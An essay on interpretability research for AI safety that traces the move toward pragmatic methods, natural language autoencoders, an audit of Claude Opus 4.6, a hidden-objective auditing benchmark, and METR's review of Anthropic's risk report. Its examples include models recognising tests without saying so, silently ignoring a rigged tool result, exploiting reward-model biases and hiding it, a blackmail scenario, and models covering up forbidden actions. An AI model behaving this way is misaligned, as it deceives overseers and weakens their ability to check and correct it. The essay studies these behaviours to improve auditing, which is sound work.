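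This case shows that a partial account can be useful for finding a problem. It doesn't establish that 8% was the true rate, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

### Should researchers still aim for a full account?

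Nanda once led the work that reverse-engineered modular addition. By December 2025 his team at DeepMind had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of networks. They had several reasons:

- The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Networks designed to be easier to read show no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading models.
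- The behaviours that matter most now involve long chains of thought and the use of tools, which most existing methods handle badly.

They also felt they had been measuring the wrong thing. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of it they mainly tried to reduce reconstruction error, without learning what a smaller error would let anyone do. They now prefer tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders did well on such tasks when researchers had no idea what was going on and needed hypotheses, but that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept to look for. The team still considers full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several.

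A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so overseers may catch less by reading what a model writes. Another is the need to find out why models have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

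Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* summarises that goal as a full, bottom-up understanding of neural networks. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism can settle questions that observing behaviour can't, such as whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, and that real understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. Many researchers still agree with him. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on this approach.

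Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the goal is achievable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a huge model may have no description both short enough for people to grasp and detailed enough to be accurate. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's representations. Their argument is close to Lillicrap and Kording's worry about Go. It is strong against an account that one person could hold in mind, but weaker against a very long account that software could store and check.

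*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach, arguing that if researchers have to beat simple methods on practical tasks, the field will keep whatever work wins the comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different uses in mind. The pragmatic approach suits debugging, where a researcher can see whether a method worked, much better than it suits ruling out problems such as deception. In his talk, Nanda says that reverse-engineering a model so completely that we can be sure it isn't deceptive is a narrow aim. That may be so, but giving up the aim doesn't give us another way to be sure, and if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, explanations may never give us one.

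### Turning activations into text and back

If a complete account isn't available, researchers have to combine partial evidence. A recent example uses natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They differ from sparse autoencoders in that they rebuild each activation vector from a piece of ordinary text:

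1. A "verbaliser", which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation vector h in place of one token of a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. A "reconstructor", which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns from the error directly, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error which descriptions lead to good reconstructions.

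The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that survives the trip through text:

share explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

After both parts were first trained on summaries of text that another Claude model had written, the descriptions kept 30% to 40% of the variation. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%, so the descriptions still lose at least 20%.

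The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the two parts could develop a private code in which, say, sentence order carries information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

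More seriously, the verbaliser fabricates details. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. False claims about the text were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once. Nobody can check claims about the model's internal state against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses.

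### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before it began to answer. These references started before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

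In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model relied on an answer it had worked out in advance, but didn't test the conclusion about deception. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

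The researchers also looked for cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't write this down. They took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any token showed that belief. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned the belief in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

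The researchers couldn't compare the measure with the model's real beliefs, so they checked whether it moved as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them the other way. It also tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic. These results are good reasons to trust the direction of a change in the measure, but not the percentages themselves.

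The result was different in an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. There, the model wrote down its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand partly explains this, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't reveal it. The method can therefore miss a belief that the model openly states.

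### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested the method on a model whose hidden behavior they already knew. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. These researchers had also trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in its scoring, not just that it added chocolate to recipes.

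Agents with natural language autoencoders could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. They also did better than other agents when both had all the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either case. For example, they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of biased scoring.

The autoencoder's advantage had limits. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, a plain text search did well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. And the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer could have missed the secret.

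The result is also ambiguous because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the secret, so it had learned about the invented documents too. It may have read the secret from the activations or partly recalled it from its own weights. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this. This uncertainty hardly matters to an auditor who just wants to find the secret, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment.

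### When agreement is evidence

Auditors are more confident when several methods point to the same conclusion. Whether they should be depends on how the methods go wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour. A method detects the behaviour 80% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the behaviour exists becomes:

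| Finding | One method | Two methods with independent errors | Two methods with identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour reported | 31% | 64% | 31% |
| Nothing found | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Two methods' errors are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If both methods always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first method's result.

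The Russian case is close to the ideal. The verbaliser can produce false descriptions, but these can't put faulty examples into the training data. The attribution graph in the arithmetic case is somewhat less independent because it relies on the same model's activations, though it processes them very differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions generally agreed with sparse-autoencoder features. This supports the descriptions' broad themes more than their details, which are often more specific than any feature.

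Agreement is much weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. Saliency methods that multiply by the input, for example, can all show the same outline of a bird. Matching descriptions from ten nearby tokens aren't ten separate findings, because the tokens share most of their context. Alignment tests have the same weakness if the model recognises them. A hundred tests that Sonnet 4.5 recognised would all have given the same reassuring result because it recognised them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the related concern that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

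Researchers can often reduce the risk that two methods miss the same hidden behaviour by choosing methods that would fail for different reasons. Finding out whether this has worked is harder, because to measure how often both methods miss the same behaviour, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know, and they usually have to create such models themselves. Behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to detect than behaviour they created, or every method may miss it.

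### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models shows how much assurance a company can get by combining such evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this:

| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
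|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment | Unlikely |

None of the four is enough on its own to support "very unlikely". That conclusion depends on combining them, and therefore on how independent their errors are. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If earlier models also recognised their tests, this could weaken both the current assessment and the record of those models.

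METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause it, rather than because of anything Anthropic had shown about the models' alignment or its own safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

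The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. More access might have raised or lowered the reviewers' confidence.

Their reasoning avoids the hardest demand on explanations, which is to prove that a model has no dangerous plan. An examiner doesn't have to prove this if the model can't carry out such a plan. But this assurance weakens as models become more capable, even if their alignment stays the same. Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access. It again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.
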